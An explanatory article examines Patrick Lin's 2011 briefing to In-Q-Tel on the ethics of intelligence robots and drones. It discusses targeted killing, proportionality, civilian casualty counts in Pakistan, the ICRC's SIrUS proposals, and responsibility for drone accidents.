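# Patrick Lin's 2011 briefing to the US intelligence community on the ethics of drones and robots

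## The briefing, the essay and the Cal Poly group's military research

Patrick Lin is a philosopher who studies the ethics of new technology and directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. On 9 November 2011 he briefed US intelligence officials on ethical problems that robots might cause them. His group lists the event as a "Technology Focus Day". In-Q-Tel, an investment firm funded by the US government that finds new technology for the CIA and other intelligence agencies, sponsored it. In mid-December *The Atlantic* published Lin's essay based on the talk, *Drone-Ethics Briefing* (2011).

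The magazine's title for the piece is narrower than its subject. Lin discusses robots of every kind in intelligence work, from mechanical insects to driverless boats, though his main real example is armed drones. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that is flown remotely or partly by software. Lin gives only a short passage to targeted killing, a state's planned killing of a particular person who is not in its custody. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group lists the piece among its publications as "Robots, Ethics, and National Intelligence", which is closer to the contents.

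### In-Q-Tel and the CIA's drones in 2011

In-Q-Tel was founded in 1999. *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* (Smith, 2014) traces the firm to a problem the CIA recognised in the late 1990s: it wanted what Silicon Valley's start-ups were making, but small start-ups had no interest in government contracts. In-Q-Tel is independent and non-profit, but it contracts only with the federal government. By 2025 it was receiving around $100 million a year from taxpayers, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). The "Q" refers to the gadget-maker in the James Bond films. One early investment, the mapping company Keyhole, became Google Earth.

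In-Q-Tel also researches companies in which it never invests and passes the results to the agencies. A CIA director of science and technology told the firm's chief executive that he valued it partly for "no surprises", because when people brought him a new technology, he could say that In-Q-Tel had briefed him on it six months earlier. Lin's talk offered the intelligence community similar advance notice of ethical issues.

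The CIA was already carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan when Lin gave his briefing. The first was in June 2004, followed by three in 2005 and three in 2006, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Drone strikes rise to one every four days* (2011). President Bush ordered a sharp escalation in mid-2008, and President Obama escalated the strikes much further. The Bureau's *Obama’s covert drone war in numbers* (2017) lists 54 strikes in 2009, all in Pakistan, and 128 there in 2010, the peak. Airwars' *Pakistan* lists 75 for 2011.

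The US campaign in Pakistan was already slowing when Lin spoke, but strikes were spreading to other countries. US strikes in Yemen, by drones and jets, began in earnest around the middle of 2011, and drone strikes in Somalia started the same year. The strike counts come from press reports, officials and researchers on the ground, and they differ somewhat between trackers. The Bureau counts 373 strikes in Pakistan under Obama, while New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) gives 353.

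Between the talk and the essay, the CIA lost a drone in Iran. On Sunday 4 December Iran's armed forces announced that they had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth aircraft, near the country's eastern border. NATO's force in Afghanistan said this might be a reconnaissance plane that had gone missing over western Afghanistan late the previous week. Two days later, as Martinez (2011) reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*, US officials told ABC News that the aircraft had been on a CIA mission. Iran showed it, nearly intact, on state television. American officials insisted that it had malfunctioned and had not been shot down, according to an AP report on Worldcrunch. On 12 December Obama confirmed that Washington had asked for it back, and Ferran (2011) noted in *Obama* that an Iranian general had already refused.

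Experts disagreed about the damage. In the Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets*, one analyst called the aircraft's systems a potential gold mine for China and Russia, while Loren Thompson of the Lexington Institute thought that foreign intelligence services already knew much of it. The timing was useful for Lin, who had a section on robots as easy targets for capture, with secret technology and data on board, and could now open the essay with an example. With that opening, the published text cannot be a word-for-word record of the talk. Longform's entry for *Drone-Ethics Briefing* calls it a transcript, but Lin wrote only that he had based the article on the briefing.

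### What In-Q-Tel asked for

Lin describes the invitation in *My CIA briefing on robot ethics*, an excerpt posted at Stanford. In-Q-Tel wanted to hear about "ethical surprises" in the agencies' line of work, beyond the familiar worries over privacy violations and illegal assassinations. Lin says the agencies cared partly because they did not want to be caught off guard by public criticism, which could derail programs, waste resources and weaken support for the country abroad. Many people in government, he says, were also genuinely concerned about "doing the right thing".

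In-Q-Tel had asked Lin to look past the drone campaign of 2011, so the essay gives no verdict on it. The request also explains the essay's odd proportions. Lin mentions privacy "for the sake of completeness" and calls the assassination charge familiar, and he gives comparable space to whether a robotic boat must stop for drowning sailors.

### Dull, dirty, dangerous and dispassionate

Lin begins with the Pentagon's existing formula that robots suit jobs that are dull, dirty or dangerous. Dull work includes long reconnaissance flights and guarding a perimeter. Dirty work includes handling hazardous material and operating after a nuclear or chemical attack. Dangerous work includes searching caves for terrorists and clearing roadside bombs.

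To these he adds a fourth D, dispassion. Robots do not feel the anger, fear, hatred, tiredness or hunger that push soldiers into atrocities. They can also keep constant watch on what the humans around them do. Lin takes the idea from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and names Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield as a sceptic, though he does not give Sharkey's reasons. He concludes that robots can do many of our jobs better and "maybe even act more ethically", at least under the stress of war.

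The argument addresses only one cause of wrongdoing. Calm does not help a machine tell a fighter from a farmer, and soldiers also commit crimes coldly, on orders. The argument also did not describe most of the machines then in service. Lin expected that in most situations a human would remain *in the loop*, controlling the machine's action, or *on the loop*, watching it with the power to veto. He added that some drone operators may be overworked and tired, which can lead to mistakes. An exhausted crew removes much of a Predator drone's advantage.

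Lin then looks ten to fifteen years ahead, past the watching, striking and sentry duty that occupied most robots in 2011. His scenarios run roughly from the ordinary to the alarming:

- In surveillance, robots might pick out faces, drugs or weapons at a distance, and swarms of tiny sensors might take over the work.
- In delivery, police teams already sent robots to hostage-takers, and an agency could use one to plant a listening device somewhere its officers cannot reach.
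- In extraction, a driverless car or helicopter might carry a suspect or an informant out of hostile territory with no American on board.
- In detention, robot guards might put an end to the kind of abuse that guards committed at Abu Ghraib.
- In interrogation, a robot might monitor a prisoner's vital signs, or even inflict pain, in place of a doctor whose oath forbids it.

He says he is speculating about these uses, not advocating them. The first three extend what police forces and armies were already doing. The reasoning for the last two, which rely on the fourth D, is weaker because someone still has to decide whom to detain and what to do to them.

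The rest of the essay sorts the possible surprises under five headings:

1. Limitations: the weak points of robots and of the people who operate them.
2. International humanitarian law: whether robots can obey the laws of war, and whether a very accurate one might break them.
3. Law and responsibility: accidents, liability, the duty to rescue, privacy and targeted killing.
4. Deception: robots as disguises, lures and Trojan horses.
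5. Broader effects: resentment abroad, lost human skills, and rivals who acquire the same machines.

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Just-war theory is the philosophical tradition on when war is justified and how combatants may fight it. Lin treats the theory as the basis of the law and moves freely between the two.

Lin asks far more questions than he answers. That suits a briefing, which is meant to warn people early, but it makes it hard to tell what the essay claims. Its firmer claims are its premises about what the law requires, what the machines can do, and how enemies and the public will react.

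### Before and after the briefing

Much of this came out of work the Navy had already paid for. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote *Autonomous Military Robotics* for the Office of Naval Research under two awards. George Bekey had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California, and Keith Abney was Lin's colleague at Cal Poly. Their report, more than a hundred pages long, covers the robots then in service, ways of programming moral behaviour, the laws of war, legal responsibility and the assessment of risk. They define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, so their discussion of robot ethics can include drones with a human pilot on the ground. The definition covers a remotely flown Predator, which makes some decisions itself, such as navigation, but not a child's remote-controlled car.

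Lin and his co-authors mainly concluded that the goal should be a military robot that acts "at least as ethically as human soldiers", rather than a perfectly ethical one. They thought this was a low standard, given how soldiers behave. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), a paper from the same awards, cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines admitted to unnecessarily mistreating a non-combatant, and fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical behaviour.

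On this view, engineers could program a robot to follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement for its mission, and treat that as a stand-in for morality, without having to solve moral philosophy. The three authors admit that even this requires a machine that can reliably tell combatants from civilians, which nobody had. Until such a machine existed, they suggested confining lethal robots to a marked "kill box", letting them fire only on other machines and weapons, or giving them only non-lethal arms.

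The human benchmark makes good sense because the realistic alternative to a robot is usually a fallible soldier. But a robot might commit fewer crimes than the average platoon and still make errors that no soldier would make, such as repeatedly firing on the same kind of harmless object. Applying the benchmark also requires knowing the robot's error rate in combat, which a developer cannot learn before sending it there.

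The essay clearly draws on this report. The 2008 text describes robots as having a "dispassionate and detached approach" and calls them "objective, unblinking observers", a phrase that Lin used again in 2011. Work between the two included Lin's paper on the unintended effects of military technology on society, posted by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS 2010). On 31 August 2011, ten weeks before the In-Q-Tel event, Lin also briefed a committee of the National Research Council and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on the ethical, legal and social implications of new military technology.

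The group's military work later widened. In January 2013 it published a report on soldiers made stronger or more alert by drugs, implants or other technology. The Greenwall Foundation, not the military, funded this report. In November 2012 and March 2013 Lin took part in the NeXTech wargames, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored to explore future weapons. An intern at Noetic Corporation, the contractor that helped organise the games, wrote in the Daily Nexus' *Questioning the Future of Technological Warfare* (2013) that they were meant to clarify the legal, ethical and political side of "game-changing" technologies.

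In *Pain Rays and Robot Swarms*, Lin (2013) is interested in cases where law, policy and ethics can conflict. In one example, set in 2025, a rogue state seems ready to use biological weapons, and the United States has a secret "counter-virus" that could destroy the stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit using the counter-virus, and using it first would set a precedent for other states.

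He and his colleagues also took these questions to bodies that try to restrain war. In May 2014 the group held an invitation-only workshop on cyberwarfare and humanitarian law at the headquarters of the International Committee of the Red Cross in Geneva. In April 2015 Lin spoke there on the ethics of autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting of experts.

The essay reappeared in revised form in January 2016 as a book chapter, *I, Spy Robot*, by Lin and Ford. They keep its opening almost word for word, along with the four Ds, most of the scenarios and many of the examples, but never mention the briefing. Most of the changes add academic caution. Lin and Ford now say that dispassion "arguably" deserves consideration, citing Arkin, and they no longer name Sharkey. They also cite sources on both sides of the worry that distance makes drone operators callous.

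Lin and Shannon Ford also added new material. They discuss Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance and conclude that targeted collection by spy robots might be justified in some cases, but indiscriminate collection probably is not. They cite the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that they read as prohibiting unconscionable weapons. They end by warning that spy robots often carry weapons, so their operators can go from watching to killing very quickly, a danger the essay had only touched on. This version is the better argued of the two and deals more directly with what the CIA was doing.

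In recent years the group has moved towards other subjects. The National Science Foundation funded its 2024 report on cyberattacks in outer space, subtitled "Generating Novel Scenarios to Avoid Surprise". The group has also run workshops on robot cooks and AI kitchens, the third at the Vatican in May 2025 and the fourth in Singapore in May 2026. It still has connections to defence. Lin and two colleagues were due to speak on space cybersecurity at Vandenberg Space Force Base in March 2025, and his biography at CETE-P, a technology-ethics centre in Prague, lists him as a senior investigator on a Defense Department project about the risks of military AI.

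### Advice or cover

The essay received modest attention, most of it friendly. Mind Hacks' *Ethics of the drone war* called it "long but engrossing". The journalist Antony Loewenstein shared it, remarking that Washington would not be the only government to fight this way. Runaway1956's post on the technology forum Slashdot, *Philosopher Patrick Lin On the Ethics of Military Robotics*, drew 146 comments, many about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. One commenter suspected that the CIA was partly trying to keep ethical discussion from halting development, but thought it good that an agency had started the discussion early.

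That suspicion applies to any ethicist who advises a security agency or takes its money. An agency that has consulted a philosopher can point to the consultation when critics complain, whatever it did with the advice. It also chooses the question, and "what might surprise us?" is more comfortable than "should we stop?" The adviser, meanwhile, has reasons to stay on good terms with the agency. Lin's NASA biography lists the CIA, DARPA and the Defense Department among the bodies he has briefed or worked with. Klare (2023), in *The Pentagon's Quest for Academic Intelligence*, complains that American universities hardly discuss such ties any more, although Pentagon money for campus research has grown massively.

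Some of what Lin and his co-authors wrote for the Navy fits the worry. They said their purpose was "not to encumber research on autonomous military robotics" but to guide it responsibly. They saw no need for a moratorium, and they hoped to head off a public backlash that would serve "no one's interests", though opponents of such weapons would surely have said it served theirs. In the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), Lin commended the Office of Naval Research for its foresight in supporting the work. The In-Q-Tel essay has a somewhat similar tone. Lin writes as a member of the team would, referring to "our adversaries" and what they might do to "us".

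Lin defends engaging on the grounds that the ethical questions would otherwise have gone undiscussed. He and his co-authors observed that the Pentagon's 2007 plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". Waiting for the public to react had gone badly with genetically modified food, and with armed robots the early mistakes would kill people. In the essay he adds that thinking about ethics first may be slower than "do first, think later", but that it helps a country win the moral high ground and matters for just policy as well as self-interest.

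His record gives this some support. He published the briefing, so critics of the CIA could use it too. In it, he called the agency's fake vaccination drive in Pakistan, part of the hunt for Osama bin Laden, very unwise. He has also criticised the Pentagon by name for hiring contractors to fly Predator surveillance missions. Stanford CIS's *Predator Drone Maker General Atomics Flying Spy Missions For the Pentagon* records his objection that this could lead to outsourcing drone strikes.

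The charge of providing cover is therefore more persuasive against the Navy report than against the briefing, because the sponsor paid for the report and the report treated the development of armed robots as more or less settled. Judging the briefing would require evidence of what the listeners did next, but neither Lin's essay nor his group's list of talks mentions a program that the CIA changed, delayed or dropped after hearing him.

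## Drone strikes under the laws of war: civilians, proportionality and accuracy

Lin's section on international humanitarian law begins with distinction, the rule that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and never aim at civilians. He reports critics' argument that robots cannot do this and so should not make their own attack decisions. He writes that a robot has a hard time telling a terrorist pointing a gun at it from a girl pointing an ice cream cone at it. People struggle too, he adds, since a terrorist might look exactly like an Afghan shepherd who carries an AK-47 to protect his goats.

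### The girl and the shepherd

Better software would help the girl, because telling a gun from a cone is a matter of recognising objects, which computers do far better now than in 2011. The shepherd is a harder case, because even a perfect view of him and his rifle would not show whether he is fighting anyone. Under Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War*, Adams sets out three conditions for direct participation that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2009: the act must threaten enough harm, cause it directly, and be part of the conflict. The shepherd meets none of these by guarding goats, but would probably meet all three if he fired at a passing patrol.

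The United States never ratified Protocol I, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual rejects many of the ICRC's concepts in favour of case-by-case analysis. Case-by-case analysis leaves room for a commander's judgement but provides even fewer rules that a programmer could encode.

The CIA's drone crews were already making judgements of this kind. Peter Bergen of New America told the Senate in 2013 that in "signature strikes" the attackers relied on patterns of suspicious activity by a group of men and did not identify particular militants. Lin is therefore right that the shepherd is a problem for people as well as machines.

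Lin took the idea of dispassion from Ronald Arkin, who had made a much fuller case for machines in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that sits between the robot's decision to attack and its weapon. The governor checks each proposed attack against constraints taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks any attack that breaks one. It also estimates the harm to nearby people and buildings.

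Arkin thought such a robot could do better than soldiers because it would not need to protect itself. It could hold fire when in doubt, while a frightened soldier at a checkpoint might shoot. He also thought it could quickly combine information from many sensors and would not ignore evidence that contradicted earlier assumptions, as people under stress often do. Arkin claimed only that robots might commit fewer violations than soldiers in narrow, well-understood situations, and he later supported a moratorium until they could do so.

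Noel Sharkey replied that no sensor could supply the facts the governor needs. Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and Sharkey saw no way to turn that into a specification. If the vision system labels the shepherd a fighter, the governor will apply its rules correctly but treat a civilian as a combatant. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that even with better sensors, a decision to kill would require a human being to weigh the particular case.

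Sharkey's objection could weaken as the technology improves, though recognising surrender or a child acting under duress will probably stay difficult for a long time. Arkin's point about self-protection seems his best, but it does little to support the case for autonomy, because the crew of a remotely flown Predator is also out of danger and able to wait.

A year after the briefing, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its own policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force in early 2026. The directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Most also need approval from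 senior officials before development and again before fielding, though some systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision are exempt.

The Pentagon deliberately chose a flexible word, "appropriate." The directive also binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which was part of Lin's audience.

### Why no ratio settles the question

On proportionality, Lin asks how many innocent people killed for every "bad guy" would be acceptable, and gives 2:1, 10:1 and 50:1 as possible rates. He says the number "hasn't been nailed down", and that a target could be so valuable that even 1,000:1 would be acceptable "to us".

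The law sets no acceptable ratio of civilian to enemy deaths. Protocol I prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that, alone or together, would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack does not become disproportionate because a bus that nobody could have foreseen drives into the blast. For the same reason, a reckless attack is not excused if it happens to miss the civilians it endangered. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, so a strike can be unlawful because waiting would have spared people.

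Suppose planners expect a missile to kill one fighter and four civilians in the next house. In one case, the fighter is about to direct a rocket barrage against a base with 300 soldiers in it, and nothing else can reach him in time. In another, he is a junior lookout whom his group would replace by morning, and tomorrow he will drive alone down an empty road. The ratio of civilian to fighter deaths is 4:1 in both cases, but a commander could reasonably defend only the first strike. If bombing an unguarded ammunition depot would kill two civilians and no fighters, the ratio would be undefined, yet the attack might well be lawful.

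Common Dreams (2016) said that the law allows more danger to civilians when the target is more valuable. This explains why Lin could imagine a ratio of 1,000:1, but the advantage would have to be enormous, such as stopping a nuclear attack. Whether a ratio is acceptable "to us" is also a separate question from whether it is lawful.

The rule's prominent American critics included W. Hays Parks, for decades the Pentagon's leading authority on the law of weapons. He thought the rule was ambiguous and complained that it rewarded enemies for hiding behind civilians by putting all the responsibility on the attacker. According to Adams, Parks lost the argument. The Pentagon's manual repeats the rule several times, although the United States is not bound by Protocol I.

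Armies sometimes set numerical limits on civilian deaths. In April 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that in Gaza the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas fighter, and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The army replied that it assesses each strike individually. A standing allowance of that kind would replace the judgement that the law requires, so it does not answer Lin's question.

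### Counting the dead in Pakistan

Three months before Lin spoke, official and independent death counts already differed widely. Loewenstein, in *The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has the facts*, relayed the Bureau's finding that at least 2,292 people had been reported killed in Pakistan since 2004, including at least 385 civilians. A US counter-terrorism official put the total at about 2,050 and said all but 50 were combatants.

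Like the strike counts, the casualty figures come mostly from news reports, though the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Drone wars* (2017) also draws on officials and academic sources. The Long War Journal, an American website that follows militant groups, relied on the Pakistani press, wire services and its own reporting. Roggio warns in *Pakistan Strikes* that exact numbers are hard to know because the Taliban controlled the areas and few reporters worked there.

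Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan* gives the Bureau's totals for the whole campaign as 430 strikes and 2,515 to 4,026 people killed, including 424 to 969 civilians. New America counted 258 to 307 civilians and 1,623 to 2,787 militants killed by the end of 2013, according to Nasir (2014). The Long War Journal's *Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* (2009) gives an earlier tally of 94 civilians and 885 militants killed. Woods (2013) reported that a secret list by Pakistani officials in the tribal areas, obtained by the Bureau, recorded 746 dead, of whom at least 147 and perhaps 220 were civilians.

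| Count | Period | Civilians killed | Others killed | Civilians per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau, from Airwars | Whole campaign | 424–969 | 2,091–3,057 | 20–32 |
| New America, from Nasir | To end of 2013 | 258–307 | 1,623–2,787 | 11–16 |
| Long War Journal | 2006 to late 2009 | 94 | 885 | 11 |
| Pakistani officials, from Woods | 2006 to 2009 | 147–220 | 526–599 | 25–42 |
| US official, from Loewenstein | To August 2011 | About 50 | About 2,000 | 2.5 |

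Where sources give ranges, the ratios compare low figures with low figures and high with high, except for the Pakistani list, which has a single total. New America's totals include about 200 to 330 dead whom it did not classify as civilians or militants. If all of them were civilians, its ratio would rise to between 23 and 28 per 100, close to the Bureau's.

The trackers' counts of civilians killed in 2011 differed widely. New America counted 3 to 9, the Long War Journal 30, and the Bureau 68 to 157. For *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, Grut and Shah (2012) reviewed the news stories the trackers had cited and found reports of 72 to 155 civilians killed, 52 of them identified by name. They found that the trackers had consulted different numbers of sources and sometimes left out data from stories on their own lists, and that New America and the Long War Journal did not always update their figures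 when later stories changed the toll. There was also no standard definition of "militant." Grut and Shah warned that their recount measured what journalists had credibly reported and could not establish how many people had died.

The official figures are the least reliable. The Associated Press reported that the US had counted 64 to 116 civilians killed outside war zones, across several countries, in Obama's first seven years. Grut and Shah give a higher range for Pakistan alone in a single year. *The New York Times* reported in May 2012 that the administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. This method would account for much of the gap.

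Some Pakistani claims overstated civilian deaths. The newspaper *Dawn* wrote in January 2010 that 140 civilians had died for every militant. It calculated that ratio by dividing more than 700 deaths by the five known leaders killed, counting everyone else as a civilian. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA’s Predator Drone Campaign* points out that *Dawn*'s own reports of individual strikes described most of the dead as militants or suspected militants.

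Even using the Bureau's highest estimate of civilian deaths and its lowest estimate of total deaths, the campaign killed about 63 civilians for every 100 other people, well below the lowest ratio Lin mentioned, 2:1. That does not make the strikes lawful, because the law applies to each attack separately and a single attack can have a much higher ratio than the average. On 17 March 2011, for instance, a strike at Datta Khel killed around 40 people at a meeting about a mining dispute, most of them civilians according to local accounts.

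### The Red Cross figures

Low (2011), in *Not Just the Skies, Robots Are Taking Over the Battlefield*, introduced a repost of Lin's essay by remarking that people invent extremely lethal weapons while trying to limit casualties. Lin's oddest legal argument starts from the same tension. He says a robot that harmed only combatants might break an ICRC rule that "bans weapons that cause more than 25% field mortality and 5% hospital mortality", because it would kill almost everyone it aimed at.

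There is no such rule. The figures come from the SIrUS Project, which the ICRC set up after a 1996 symposium of doctors and weapons experts in Montreux. The name comes from "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", which means harm to combatants beyond what a military purpose requires. The law forbids weapons that cause such harm by their nature, but nobody had an objective way to measure it. Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, and his colleagues looked for one in the ICRC's records of 26,636 war-wounded people admitted to hospital and in military medical data.

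They wanted a baseline for ordinary bullets, bombs and shells, against which doctors and lawyers could compare new weapons. As Coupland, in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause “Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering”*, explains, they proposed that a weapon should count as causing superfluous injury if its design foreseeably had any one of these effects:

- a specific disease, abnormal bodily or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
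- death in the field for more than 25% of those it injured, or in hospital for more than 5%;
- very large wounds, which the Red Cross classifies as grade 3;
- injuries with no well-recognised and proven treatment.

Field mortality in the data did not exceed 22%. Among patients who reached hospital within a day, 4.0% of those with fragment wounds and 4.6% of those with bullet wounds died. The thresholds were just above these death rates from ordinary weapons.

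In 1999 the ICRC presented a softer version to states at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. It asked them to check whether a new weapon's design would cause effects outside the baseline and, if so, to weigh those effects against its military usefulness and look for lawful alternatives. The list of effects replaced the 25% and 5% cut-offs with "virtually inevitable death in the field" and a high hospital death rate.

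A sniper's rifle might seem to fail the mortality test, because a good sniper may well kill more than a quarter of the people he hits. Coupland avoids this result by separating a weapon's design, which includes the energy of a rifle bullet, from its use, which includes a sniper's choice to aim at the head. This distinction preserves the criterion, but it also defeats Lin's argument, which treats good aim as a defect in the weapon.

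Government experts discussed the project near Vevey, Switzerland, in January 2001. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, reports that the main criticism was legal. Whether an injury is superfluous depends partly on what the weapon achieves militarily, so the medical criteria supplied "only half the equation". Coupland's article with two colleagues, *New wars, new weapons?* (2002), acknowledges that the experts did not broadly accept the specific proposals, though all agreed that states should review new weapons.

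Parks (2001), in *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*, says the ICRC then let the project lapse. He was a fierce opponent of it, but his account is consistent with the ICRC's next step, which was a guide to help states set up their own reviews. The proposed thresholds had failed a decade before Lin's briefing, and the ICRC had never had the power to make them law by itself.

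Lin also conflates accuracy in choosing whom to shoot with accuracy in killing them, though the two have no fixed connection. A robot might shoot 100 people, all of them fighters, of whom 20 die in the field and 80 reach hospital, where three die. Its targeting is perfect, yet its field mortality is 20% and its hospital mortality 3.75%, both under the SIrUS limits. A careless robot that shot 60 fighters and 40 civilians could produce the same death rates.

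### Weapons that make death inevitable

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 gives Lin's worry better support. In it, states agreed that the only legitimate aim in war was to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling men was enough for this. Weapons would exceed that aim if they "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable". A robot that put every bullet through the heart would seem to make death inevitable in this sense.

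The International Court of Justice updated the argument in 1996, when it described unnecessary suffering as harm greater than is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military objective. A soldier under fire aims at the chest because he cannot count on hitting an arm. A robot with superhuman aim and no need to protect itself might be able to hit the arm every time, which would make killing look avoidable and a lethal shot harder to justify.

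Parks would have rejected this. His test, which the Pentagon adopted, prohibits a weapon only if the suffering it causes is clearly disproportionate to the intended objective, and he thought some suffering by combatants was necessary. Most military lawyers also regard killing an enemy fighter as a legitimate objective in itself, and hold that a soldier may shoot to kill an enemy who has not surrendered and is not helpless.

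Autonomy complicates Coupland's distinction between a weapon's design and its use. If a manufacturer programs a robot always to shoot at the head, that aim is part of the robot's design. Coupland acknowledged that the part of the body a weapon hits can depend on either design or use, and his article raises the question of whether to prohibit weapons that target vital organs. Lin could have made a reasonable case against a robot built to guarantee death, but the robot in his example was merely accurate.

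A broader objection rests on the Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under the clause, people in war remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", even where no treaty covers the case. Lin discussed it together with the right to life when he spoke at the United Nations in April 2015. This objection concerns whether a machine may decide to kill at all, however few mistakes it makes. Lin raised the same concern in one sentence of the 2011 essay, about the ethics of creating machines that kill on their own.

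Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause can prohibit without a treaty, and public conscience is hard to measure. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz later found that opposition fell when people were told the weapons would protect their own troops. The ICRC convened experts on the subject in 2014 and, as its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records, again in March 2016. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This was a request for new law, which suggests that the ICRC did not think the clause had already settled the matter.

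### Does a war have to be a fair fight?

Lin's last objection to the perfect robot is that it threatens "an implicit value of a fair fight", which he says comes from just-war theory. He gives the example of poison, which he says was banned for being "inhumane and too effective". But states did not ban poison because it hit its targets too reliably. Under just-war theory, a war must have a just cause, its fighters must spare civilians, and the harm must be proportionate. None of these requirements obliges an army to give its enemy an even chance, and the legitimacy of ambushes and long-range artillery has never depended on doing so.

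A year before the briefing, Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former US Air Force officer, had gone much further, arguing in *Moral Predators* (2010) that states have a duty to use drones. He reasoned that anyone who orders a person to carry out a justified task must not expose that person to a risk of death that does nothing to help the task. For example, an army with a bomb-disposal robot should not send a soldier to do the same job by hand. By the same reasoning, a commander must use a drone if it can carry out a justified strike as well as a crewed aircraft can.

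Strawser's duty holds only if the strike is justified and the drone does not make the crew worse at sparing civilians, and his argument covers only aircraft that people fly remotely. Within those limits, he rejected the complaint that drones are unfair. He argued that pilots fighting for a just cause have done nothing to deserve death, that their enemies have no right to a fair chance of killing them, and that men with rifles already had little chance against a crewed jet.

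The legal scholar Paul Kahn offered the best defence of Lin's intuition in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Kahn argued that soldiers may kill one another regardless of personal guilt because each threatens the other. When one side faces no risk, that justification weakens, and the killing starts to resemble policing, where officers need evidence against the individual. Strawser can reply that the targets may still threaten civilians or allied troops. That reply is much more convincing for a rocket crew than for a man whom the CIA kills far from any battle.

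Jai Galliott, answering Strawser in 2012, argued that extreme imbalance between the two sides can affect whether going to war is just. A government that risks no pilots may fight when it should have negotiated. Strawser's duty applies only once the mission is justified. Galliott's objection seems stronger than the one about unfairness, and it does not depend on the charge of cowardice.

Lin asked about a different duty, owed to bystanders. If drones allow more precise strikes, he asked, must a state use them to reduce civilian deaths? Protocol I suggests so, since it requires attackers to choose feasible means that minimise harm to civilians. Whether drones meet that requirement depends on their results. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, studied classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that drone strikes were about ten times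 as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, and he attributed part of the difference to training.

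## Responsibility for harm and the legality of targeted killing

Lin asks whether the robot, its operator or its programmer is responsible when a robot harms the wrong people. He also wonders whether manufacturers will demand a release from liability, like the licence agreements people accept when they install software. He introduces these questions with three real accidents, but he got details of each one wrong, and some of the errors change who was to blame.

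### Three accidents

Lin says that a Shadow, a small surveillance drone, crashed into a military cargo plane in Afghanistan in September 2011. The collision happened on 15 August, and the plane ran into the drone. An Army colonel quoted in sUAS News' *C130 and RQ 7 collision, fingers pointing at C130 crew* (2011) said the Shadow was where it was supposed to be, circling near a runway as air traffic control had instructed. He managed drone capabilities for the Army, so he had a reason to defend the machine, but the investigation's reported findings support his account. According to sUAS News' *Hercules did run down RQ-7B in Afghanistan* (2013), investigators found that the plane had departed from procedure and overtaken the drone, and that airspace management was also at fault. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the plane landed with light damage and an unharmed crew.

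A Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, strayed off course on 2 August 2010 during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to FlightGlobal (2010). It should then have returned to base, but it flew 23 miles the wrong way. The likely reason, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), is that a command reached the aircraft just as it was about to start its lost-contact routine, and a software flaw made it abandon the routine. Operators regained control from another ground station.

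Lin writes that the helicopter was heading towards restricted airspace over Washington, while Lin and Ford write that it was inside that airspace. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it entered the restricted zone, but that the Navy said it was about 40 miles from the city. Of the three accidents, this is the only one in which the programmers seem mainly to blame.

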